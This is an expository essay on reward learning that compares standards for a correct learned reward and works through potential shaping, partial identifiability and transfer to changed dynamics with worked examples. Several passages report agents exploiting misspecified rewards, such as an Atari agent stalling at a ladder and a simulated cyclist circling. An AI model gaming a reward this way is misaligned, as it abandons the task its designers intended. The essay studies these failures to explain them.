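# Structural identity and behavioural equivalence as standards for a correctly learned objective

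## Rewards, policies and the standards for calling a learned objective correct

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers an objective from human data instead of receiving one from a programmer. The data may show people carrying out a task or record their judgements about which of two outcomes is better. The program uses the data to build a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of a task. An agent, the part of the system that acts, then learns to collect as high a total as it can. Researchers took up the approach because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must insert a peg using camera images. The task is simple, but engineers usually have to learn the reward for it from data.

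A learned reward can be judged correct by two standards. Structural identity requires it to be the same as the intended reward, either as a function or in its inner workings. Behavioural equivalence is weaker, requiring only that the two rewards lead to the same behaviour. A learned reward can meet the second standard without meeting the first because many different reward functions make the same behaviour best. Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, accordingly treats an objective as a class of reward functions that have the same best policies however the environment works. On that view, a learned reward need not match one exact function to be correct.

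### States, actions and returns

The usual formal model of a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. Its dynamics are the probabilities that taking an action in one state leads to each possible next state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition, in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

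Suppose a delivery robot starts in a hall with doors to three rooms, A, B and C. It can try a door or wait. The doors stick, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot in the hall. Once inside a room, the robot stays there. The reward is 10 for entering A, 6 for entering B, 1 for entering C and 0 for every other transition.

A trajectory is one run of states and actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a robot that gets into A at the first attempt has a return of 10, and one that gets in at the third attempt has a return of 0.9² × 10, or 8.1. A policy's value is its expected return, the average over all possible trajectories, weighted by their probability. If V is the expected return of trying door A until it opens, then V = 0.8 ×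 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 9.76. Trying only door B has an expected return of 5.85, and trying only door C has one of 0.98. Going for A is therefore the optimal policy, and expected return ranks all other policies in order below it.

The reward and the dynamics are separate parts of the model. A caretaker who locks door A changes what the robot can achieve, and perhaps which policy is best, but not the reward for each room. Much of the appeal of learning a reward rather than simply copying a policy is that the reward can, in principle, be reused in a new building.

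### Learning a reward from people

Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations of an expert performing a task and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal, or nearly optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell derived three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and found in each case that too many rewards fit. A reward of zero everywhere fits any expert, because it makes every policy optimal. An algorithm therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the candidates. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the main algorithms as different rules of this sort; Ng and Russell's was to prefer a reward under which the expert beats every alternative policy by a margin. More data of the same kind will not remove the problem, since someone who watches an expert go to room A a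 thousand times learns that A is best but not how B and C compare. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

How much it matters whether a learned reward matches the true one depends on the observer's purpose. Ng and Russell aimed both to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that behave well. A biologist studying what an animal wants is interested in the reward itself, while an engineer may accept any reward that produces the right behaviour.

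The other common source of data is comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent at work and asked which was better. A neural network gave each step a predicted reward. If r₁ and r₂ are the totals for the two clips, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

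P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which works like the rating system in chess. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit people's answers. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function to write down.

Developers of language models use the same method, with two responses to one prompt in place of the two clips. They typically make the reward model by replacing the final output layer of a trained language model with a part that produces a single score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that comparisons reveal only differences in reward. A response that scores 2 beats one that scores 1 with probability 0.73, and adding 5 to both scores does not change that probability. Doubling both scores raises it to 0.88 but does not change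 which response is better. Any sensible definition of "the same reward" therefore has to allow for the fact that an added constant never affects such data, while a change of scale affects the predicted probabilities but not the choice of the best option.

### The standards, from strictest to loosest

Internal identity requires that the learned objective be computed from the same quantities as the intended one, and in the same way. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, describe a learned reward that seems correct but fails this standard. Their agent moved around a small grid and earned 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The true rule checks whether the agent now covers a block that was visible before the move. They trained a network directly on the true rewards, which is easier than learning from people, and found that it made little use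 of the picture from before the move. It had learned something closer to "output 0 if a goal block is visible, otherwise 1". The two rules agree on ordinary transitions because the block disappears from view only when the agent stands on it. When they erased the block by hand, the network output nearly 1, as if the agent had reached the goal.

Policies trained on this odd reward did about as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a second version of the grid with two goals. But Michaud and colleagues describe an environment with an object that removes all the goal blocks. An agent optimizing the learned reward would go straight to that object and get a true return of zero.

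If two rewards agreed on every possible input, how each was computed would make no difference to behaviour. Looking inside is still useful because nobody can test every input, and how a reward is computed is evidence about the untested ones. Tools for doing this now exist for language-model reward models too; *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for tracing which parts of such a model push its score up or down. Internal identity is difficult to use as a standard because it requires an original to compare with. In the grid the original is a short piece of code, but no such original is available for a person's preferences.

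Function identity disregards inner workings and requires the learned reward to equal the true one on every transition, including transitions that cannot occur in the training environment, up to an added constant and, where only choices matter, a positive scale. The constant is harmless in a task that never ends. For example, adding 1 to the reward for every transition in the robot's world, including those where it stays in a room, raises every policy's return by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and doesn't change their order. Function identity is still stricter than most uses need. For instance, it rejects rewards that differ from the true one only by potential shaping, a kind of added bonus that never changes which policies are optimal.

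A looser standard is that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a stated environment. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) grant that having the same optimal policies is enough for someone who will compute an optimal policy, but they add that real training algorithms often stop short of one. When that happens, the learned reward also needs to rank the suboptimal policies correctly.

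A still looser standard requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies in the stated environment, regardless of how they rank the other policies. The loosest standard requires only that an agent trained on the learned reward behaves as intended in one test environment while someone is watching.

Internal identity implies function identity, which implies the same ranking of all policies, which implies the same optimal policies. The converses do not hold. None of the four guarantees good behaviour in a test, because that also depends on how well the agent was able to learn.

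An example from Gleave and colleagues shows how the standards differ. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the machine learns a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. Suppose the learned reward in the robot's hall is 10 for A, 1 for B and 6 for C. The robot correctly goes to A. If A becomes unreachable, the robot goes to C, the room the user likes least. Its true expected return is then 0.98, when 5.85 was possible, so its regret, the true return lost by following the learned reward, is about 4.9.

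| Standard | Door A opens | Door A locked |
|---|---|---|
| Internal identity | fails | fails |
| Function identity | fails | fails |
| Same ranking of all policies | fails | fails |
| Same optimal policies | holds | fails |
| Same observed behaviour | holds | fails |

In the middle row, the policy "try only B" beats "try only C" under the true reward but loses to it under the learned one, even while door A still works. Checking the full ranking would therefore have caught the mistake in the original building, without anyone having to foresee the lock. The two looser standards can catch it only if the person applying them includes a building without A. A claim of behavioural equivalence therefore means little until someone specifies the environments it covers.

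Bisimulation also appears in discussions of when two systems count as the same, but it does not belong in this order because it is a relation between states. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same rewards and lead, with the same probabilities, to states that are again bisimilar. One can compare whole environments by comparing their starting states. The dynamics therefore have to match too. A hall with sticking doors and a hall with smooth ones may have the same reward function, but they are not bisimilar, because an attempt at door A succeeds with probability 0.8 in the first and with certainty in the second. The three rooms are bisimilar to each other once the robot is inside, because nothing further happens in any of them.

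### Judging a reward by the policy it produces

Most researchers have used the loosest standard. They train a policy on the learned reward, run it and look at what it does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and trace it back to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. Its appeal is obvious, since people ultimately care about behaviour.

The method can produce both false negatives and false positives. If the reward is right but the training algorithm fails to find a good policy for it, the result is a false negative. The bad behaviour counts against the reward, and the rollouts alone do not show which part of the system is at fault. A false positive occurs when the reward is wrong but the test environment does not expose the error, as with the robot that goes to A. False positives seem more worrying because they give nobody a reason to look further. Testing in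 a second environment helps only with errors that the second environment happens to expose. Gleave and colleagues note that any test which treats a reward model as a black box is informative only about the transitions visited during the test. This limit applies to their own method of comparing rewards directly as much as to rollouts.

Rollouts are also resource-intensive, and in some fields dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, work on rewards for pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses and motorway driving. They score a learned reward by taking 500 trajectories that begin in the same state, ranking them by the learned reward and by the true one, and measuring how closely the two rankings agree. This comes closer to the ranking standard than a rollout does and needs no new policy for each candidate reward,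 but it ranks trajectories rather than policies. When chance plays a part, a policy's expected return depends on how much better one trajectory is than another, which a ranking leaves out. The score also requires a known true reward, which is available in a simulation but not in a hospital.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training or testing and those encountered in use. The term covers three different things, and a learned reward can work under one of them but fail under another.

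The dynamics may change, so that the same actions in the same states lead elsewhere, as when someone locks door A. A less drastic example uses two reward functions, Path and Cliff, that Gleave and colleagues designed for a three-by-three grid. The two have the same optimal policy when every move goes where the agent intends, but different ones when the agent is likely to slip. Under Cliff, it then becomes best to walk along the top row, accepting a penalty of 1, to avoid a square with a penalty of 4.

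A second possibility is that the agent meets familiar states at different rates. Imagine that the training data contain only one visit to room C in a hundred runs. An error of 5 in the reward for C then adds only 0.05 to the average error per run, so it will barely show up in a test on similar data. An agent that heads for C every time meets the error every time. This can happen without any change to the building. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, observe that optimising a learned reward necessarily causes such a shift, because the agent moves towards whatever the reward scores highly, so good accuracy on a test set guarantees little about the resulting policy. The ranking standard does protect against this shift, because with the dynamics fixed, a new pattern of visits can only come from a different policy, and the standard already covers all policies.

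Lastly, the agent may reach states it has never seen. Suppose builders add a room D. The data contain nothing about D, and two rewards that ranked every policy alike in the old building may differ completely there. Function identity would rule this out if it held for D as well, but no observation from the old building can establish that it does. Skalse and colleagues conclude in their 2022 paper that no guarantee is possible when the reachable states in training and in use are very different, and that the learned reward then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is what the algorithm tends to assume where it has no data.

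## Proofs for a fixed environment: what data reveal and what use requires

For an environment that never changes, one can prove exactly which differences between two rewards affect behaviour. The best-known proof came out of attempts to make agents learn faster. An agent that receives no reward until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Engineers therefore use reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes updated in 2025, traces the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work with animals in the 1930s.

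Badly chosen reward bonuses change the task. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a few states. The cyclist loses 1 for each step and receives 100 for reaching the goal. If it also receives a bonus of 3 for each step forward, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so it gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If later rewards are not discounted, it can collect more than 100 by repeating these two steps.

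### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot go wrong like this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each transition from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives a bonus when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses it again when it moves down. Ng and colleagues proved that such bonuses leave the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics.

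The proof adds up the bonuses along one run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the next, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. This is a telescoping sum, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy's return from s₀ shifts by the same amount.

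A chain has a start state, a middle state and a goal state where the run ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise, and the states' potentials are 0, 5 and 0. Adding the potentials changes the reward for moving from the start to the middle from 0 to 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the reward for moving from the middle to the goal from 1 to 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4. Waiting in the middle now gives a reward of −0.5 per step, and going back to the start gives −5.

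| Policy | True return from the start | Shaped return from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 |
| Go to the middle and wait for ever | 0 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 0 |
| Go back and forth for ever | 0 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 on every round |

The shaped reward fails function identity by a wide margin, but it leads to the same behaviour as the original reward. Someone who saw only the shaped numbers would conclude that the agent should seek the middle and avoid the goal. Every outward step of the loop gives a reward of 4.5. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common statement that a loop gives no shaping reward. Single steps may give a large shaping reward, but the discounted total is the same for every policy, so looping gains nothing.

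The cancellation works from any state. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s), which does not depend on the action, so the differences in Q between actions do not change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal. Shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, so it meets both the ranking standard and the looser standard about optimal policies.

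A good potential can also make a task much easier. Let V*(s) be the expected return from s under an optimal policy; in the chain it is 0.9 at the start and 1 in the middle. With Φ = V*, every correct move gets a reward of exactly 0 and every mistake gets an immediate negative reward, such as −0.1 for waiting in the middle, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. According to *Reward Shaping*, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of Q has the same advantages. This suggests thinking of a potential as a hint about the task, not as part of the objective. The technique is still in use. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), on robots that handle objects with precision, repeats the telescoping argument to show that its reward model's shaping term does not alter the optimal policy.

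The theorem requires the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) to vanish. If a run in the chain stops after two steps, a policy of waiting in the middle has a shaped return of 0.9² × 5 = 4.05, compared with 0.9 for reaching the goal. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates the leftover term that a time limit produces when an agent navigates a grid containing lava. It also shows that the theorem implies little about learning. In one set-up, the potential rises as the agent nears the goal, and the states that end a run have potential zero. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns a bonus of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns a bonus of 0.5. The bonuses over a whole run have the same total whether the agent ends in the lava or at the goal, so they don't affect an optimal policy. But the bonus alone is a poor signal for an agent that hasn't yet learned what follows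 a step.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential shaping or multiplication by a positive number can make a bad policy optimal. *Reward Shaping* calls this a partial converse because it depends on an assumption about which transitions are possible, and credits Evan Porteus with a 1975 result similar to the main theorem. So for someone who knows nothing about the dynamics, shaping and positive scaling are nearly the only safe changes to the reward.

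### What else is harmless when the dynamics are known

When the dynamics are known, further differences between the learned and true rewards become harmless. In the robot's hall, the true expected reward for an attempt at door A is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Suppose a learned reward gives 5 for getting into A and 20 for failing. The expected reward is still 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. No policy can raise it by failing more often per attempt, because the door sticks with probability 0.2 whatever the policy is.

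Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution: changing the rewards for the possible next states S′ while keeping their expected value, for each state and action, under the given dynamics. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value at all, since they enter the average with weight zero. To see why nothing else changes, write Q as the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of what follows:

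Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)].

This equation contains only the average of R. Anyone who knows Q, the policy and the dynamics can solve it for that average but cannot recover the individual rewards. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, as some earlier work assumed, this ambiguity disappears because the reward equals its average.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment if and only if potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turn one into the other. The list doesn't need to include adding a constant separately for a task that never ends, because that is a form of potential shaping. With γ at 0.9, for example, adding 1 to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of −10 everywhere.

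Having the same optimal policies is a looser condition, and it allows what Skalse and colleagues call optimality-preserving transformations. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, to serve as the new optimal value. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one if some choice of Ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old reward. The optimal actions must reach the new value and all others must fall short, by however much one likes. The mistaken reward from the hall, which gave 10 for A, 1 for B and 6 for C, passes this test. An attempt at A is worth 9.76, the same as the value of the hall. An attempt at B is worth 2.56 and one at C 6.56. Both fall short, and the condition is indifferent to which falls shorter.

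### Matching data to use

These classes of interchangeable rewards make it possible to ask whether a given kind of data is good enough. Skalse and colleagues represent a data source as a function f that takes the true reward and returns the data it would produce. Two rewards belong to the same class if f returns the same data for both. No amount of further data can then separate them, a situation known in statistics as partial identifiability. A use of the learned reward, such as computing an optimal policy, is likewise a function g, and its classes group together the rewards that would serve equally well. The data suffice if

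f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. In other words, the data must never confuse two rewards that the use needs to tell apart. They may confuse others freely.

How much a demonstration reveals depends on how the demonstrator chooses. For an expert who always acts optimally, the proof assumes that the expert sometimes takes each optimal action. Trying door C would be optimal under an all-zero reward, so if the expert never tries C, that reward is ruled out.

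A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes worse mistakes less often. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where the advantage A is the action's Q-value minus the best action's, and β measures how reliable the demonstrator is. In the hall, with β = 1, the demonstrator tries door A about 70 per cent of the time, waits 27 per cent, tries B 3 per cent and almost never tries C. Attempts at B are about 55 times as common as attempts at C. The natural logarithm of 55 is about 4, so an observer can infer that an attempt at B is worth 4 more than one at C. The mistaken reward would predict the opposite pattern, so these data would show that it is wrong.

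The table lists what remains undetermined with unlimited data of each kind, and whether the data suffice for use in the same environment.

| Data | What remains undetermined | Enough for an optimal policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, showing every optimal action | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes | Almost never |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
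| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least scale and rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of rewards and leaves zero at zero | Not always | Not always |
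| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | At least scale, shaping with equal potential at all starting states and rewards for unreachable transitions | Not always | Not always |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the outcomes, while choosing well under uncertainty also requires knowing how far apart they are. In a one-step task where a safe action earns 1.2 and a gamble earns 2 or 0 with equal chance, the safe action is better, because the gamble is worth 1 on average. If the safe action earned 0.8, the gamble would be better, yet a perfect judge would rank the three outcomes in the same order in both cases. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model errs less often when the gap between two outcomes is larger, so the error rate can be used to measure the gap. Such a judge prefers the outcome worth 2 to the safe one 69 per cent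 of the time if the safe one is worth 1.2, and 77 per cent if it is worth 0.8.

If fragments can be any length, the method can determine the rewards exactly, because comparing one transition with an empty fragment, which has a return of 0, gives that transition's reward directly. The added constant stays unknown only if all fragments are the same length.

Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison often enough to know its probability. Someone who picks the wrong clip one time in ten, however much better the other clip is, reveals no more than a perfect judge. Choices between gambles can also show how much better one outcome is than another, without relying on mistakes. If a person's preferences between gambles follow expected return, those preferences determine the reward up to scale, shaping with equal potential at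 all starting states, and the rewards for unreachable transitions.

Combining data sources helps only if they leave different ambiguities about the reward. Knowing Q determines the potential but leaves S′-redistribution open. Knowing the return of every complete run does roughly the reverse, so the two together narrow down the reward more than either does alone. However, Skalse and colleagues find that in a single environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities.

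### Correctness relative to use

On this account, whether a learned reward is correct depends on what it is used for. The reward that confuses B with C is correct for running the robot in the original hall but not for ranking the robot's policies. The shaped reward in the three-state chain is correct for both purposes, but it would still mislead someone who wanted to know what the task's designer valued.

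This is a strong argument against demanding function identity by default, but its guarantees cover only one known environment. S′-redistribution is harmless only under the dynamics that define it, and a theorem about transfer to new dynamics shows that the guarantee may mostly fail elsewhere. The account also assumes unlimited data, so it gives an upper limit on what a method could learn but does not show how close a method will get with a few thousand comparisons.

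The proofs also don't guarantee that people behave as the learning algorithm assumes. Skalse and Abate point out that people are not reliably optimal or Boltzmann-rational. For instance, they discount the future differently from the standard model and react to risk. A mistaken assumption of this kind can make the learned reward wrong even with a fixed environment and unlimited data.

### When means count as ends

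A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this example to introduce a problem with comparing clips, which is that people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next. They may prefer a clip in which an agent reaches a door that leads to the goal, even though the agent has not yet achieved anything.

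In Marklund and colleagues' model, a person judges a clip by its rewards plus V* of the state where it ends, where V* now measures how much better the future looks than the long-run average. The usual algorithm assumes that the person counts only rewards. They prove that if the data compare single transitions from the same state, and those comparisons link all the states, the algorithm learns V* plus a constant instead of the reward. From longer clips, it learns a mixture of the reward and V*. They call this conflation and define its degree β as the weight on V* in the mixture (1 − β)r + βV*, ignoring scale and added constants. This β is unrelated to the demonstrator's reliability.

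Such a mixture can do considerable harm, even though it resembles shaping and rewards the agent for making progress as a person would. A three-state example shows this. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an instrumental state, a means to the goal, where it earns −1. It can stay there or move to the terminal goal, where it earns M before returning to the common state. The aim is to maximise the average reward per step.

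Marklund and colleagues use M = 20 and ε = 1/15 as an illustration. With these values, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average, 15 in the common state and one in each of the others. The best policy keeps cycling and averages 19/17 (about 1.12) per step. Staying in the instrumental state forever averages −1, the worst result possible. Solving their equations with the common state set to 0 gives the following rewards.

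| State | True reward | Value V* | Learned reward with β = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 16.8 | 1.31 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.9 |

The learned reward still gives the goal about 15 times as much as the means. But the agent can visit the goal only once in 17 steps, so cycling earns an average of (1.31 + 19.9)/17, or about 1.25, per step, while staying at the means earns 1.31. An agent that optimises the learned reward therefore stops one step short of the goal and stays there.

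Less conflation is needed to cause this as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to revisit. One per cent is enough if M is 1,000 and ε is 1/200. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that for any fixed degree of conflation above zero, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the optimal policy under the learned reward the worst one under the true reward. With complete conflation, where the algorithm learns V* itself, M and ε need not be extreme. If ε is 1/15, any M above about 1.08 is enough.

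The difference from potential shaping is in how the agent collects the bonus. In the three-state chain, a potential of 5 in the middle state adds 4.5 on arrival and then subtracts 0.5 for every step the agent waits there. Suppose instead that the learned reward adds just 0.2 for every step that ends in the middle. Waiting there for ever then has a return of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, while going on to the goal has a return of 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, so waiting is better. The potential was 25 times as large but did no harm, because later penalties cancelled the bonus for arriving.

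Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and colleagues on algorithms that learn the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, and treat it as the reward. Although this reward includes V*, it preserves the optimal policies. This follows from the results above, because in a task with discounting, shaping with Φ = V* and then averaging over the next state gives exactly Q* − V*. However, Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly in a set of tasks with definite endings when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

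The conflated reward fails both function identity and behavioural equivalence, since its optimal policy is wrong in the environment where the algorithm learned it, so the example gives no reason to prefer function identity. It does undermine the assumption that a reward with nearly the right numbers will produce nearly the right behaviour. The shaped reward in the chain produced perfect behaviour even though its numbers were far from correct, which is why researchers have developed reward distances that ignore shaping.

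The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can visit high-reward states only rarely but can often visit states with high value and below-average reward. They have not proved this, and they concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly. Their best evidence from practice is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward for this game, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The evidence from a second game, Private Eye, is less clear. The agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window instead of catching the suspect, but it sometimes jumped and missed, so the learned reward may also have credited near misses.

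## Proofs for changed environments: when equal behaviour requires an equal reward

A robot can stay where it is or take a lift, which is equally likely to stop at the first or the second floor. The true reward is 1 for reaching either floor, while a learned reward is 3 for the first floor and −1 for the second. Both rewards are 0 for staying. A ride gives 1 on average under both rewards, so the robot takes the lift whichever one it follows. An engineer then repairs the lift so that it always goes to the second floor. A ride still gives 1 under the true reward, but it now gives −1 under the learned one. If the robot follows the learned reward, it stays where it is and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1 each time it has the choice.

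The two rewards differ by S′-redistribution, which is harmless only under the dynamics that define it. Skalse and colleagues proved that, once the dynamics change, such a difference can make an action look as good or as bad as one likes. Let R₁ be the true reward, τ₁ the dynamics during training and τ₂ the dynamics in use, and choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action. Then there is a reward R₂ that gives every action the same expected reward as R₁ under τ₁, but for which

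E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a) under τ₂

for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

For each action, the proof uses two linear equations: the rewards for the possible next states must average to the old value under the old probabilities and to L(s, a) under the new ones. Two different lists of probabilities, each adding up to 1, are never multiples of each other, so a solution always exists. If x and y are the learned rewards for the first and second floors, the equations for the lift are 0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and y = L. Setting L to −1 gives x = 3 and y = −1, as above. Setting it to −1,000 gives x = 1,002 and y = −1,000, and the robot would still behave perfectly in the unrepaired building.

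A slight change in the dynamics can make a ride look worth −1, but only if the learned rewards are extreme. If the repair shifts the chances from 50:50 to 49:51, the rewards must be 101 and −99 to have this effect. If every reward must lie between −10 and 10, the same repair lowers the apparent value of a ride from 1 to 0.82 at worst. The theorem shows only that some bad rewards fit the data, not that an algorithm will pick one.

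The result covers every kind of data that can be computed from Q, including demonstrations by optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts. It does not cover noisy comparisons of short clips, because the judge sees which floor the robot reached and can rate each floor separately. These comparisons would reveal the error in the lift example, provided both floors were possible destinations before the repair.

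### Rewards for states and actions alone

The theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state. A learner that bases the reward only on the state and action has to give "take the lift" a single value, which the data set at 1. The robot then behaves correctly after the repair, but only because the two floors are worth the same. If the true rewards were 3 and −1, the demonstrations would be the same, the learner would again choose 1, and the robot would ride to the second floor even though the true reward for doing so is −1. Skalse and colleagues note that a designer can usually avoid next-state rewards by adding auxiliary states to the model, but that a learner may have no data about those states.

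Most proofs about transfer assume state-action rewards. Under that assumption, potential shaping can change the optimal policy when the dynamics change. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics, but their bonus, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), depends on the state the agent actually reaches. A learner that assigns rewards to state-action pairs has to average the bonus over the possible next states, and that average depends on the old dynamics.

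The three-state chain with potentials 0, 5 and 0 shows the difference. Its shaped rewards were 4.5 for stepping to the middle, −4 for going on to the goal and −5 for going back. Suppose the step out of the start now fails one time in ten. If the bonus depends on the next state, a failed attempt earns 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and reaching the goal remains optimal. If the learner has instead recorded 4.5 as the reward for the action of stepping forward, the agent receives it even when the step fails. Under that recorded reward, going back and forth between the start and the middle has a return of 2.49, compared with 1.38 for heading to the goal. The agent therefore never reaches the goal, and its true return is 0 instead of a possible 0.89. A failure rate of 5 per cent is also enough to make the agent go back and forth.

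Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a theorem by Cao and colleagues about how much freedom a single expert leaves. It concerns an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises the expected return plus a bonus for variety. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Such an expert tries every action sometimes and better ones more often, much like the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. If π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, the rewards that explain this behaviour are exactly those of the form

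r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of arriving in s′, the sum runs over all next states, and v can be any function of the state. The terms in v are an averaged shaping bonus with potential −v. One expert in one environment therefore leaves one free number for every state.

### Learning from two environments

A second environment can remove this freedom, because a shaping bonus that explains the behaviour in one building generally fails to explain it in another. Rolland and colleagues credit Amin and Singh with the first study of this idea. In Amin and Singh's setting, the learner chooses the environments in which it watches an expert, and it can recover the reward up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues then showed that two environments can suffice under a condition they called value-distinguishing. The condition concerns all possible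 pairs of value functions, so it is hard to check in a particular case.

Rolland and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent condition that a computer can check. Suppose two experts have the same reward but act under different dynamics, T₁ and T₂, with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Each expert's behaviour gives a formula for the reward, with unknown values v₁ or v₂. Setting the formulas equal gives, for every action a,

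[I − γ₁T₁(a)]v₁ − [I − γ₂T₂(a)]v₂ = λ log π₂(a) − λ log π₁(a).

Here T₁(a) is the table of transition probabilities for action a, I is the identity matrix, and π₁(a) lists the probability of action a in each state. Everything on the right is observable. With |S| states, there are 2|S| unknown values on the left. Behaviour never reveals an added constant, so at best the data settle everything else. This happens if and only if

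rank M = 2|S| − 1,

where M has a block of rows [I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a)] for each action. The rank counts how many of the equations are independent. In words, the two environments must differ so much in their effects that no shaping bonus, other than a constant, can pass unnoticed in both.

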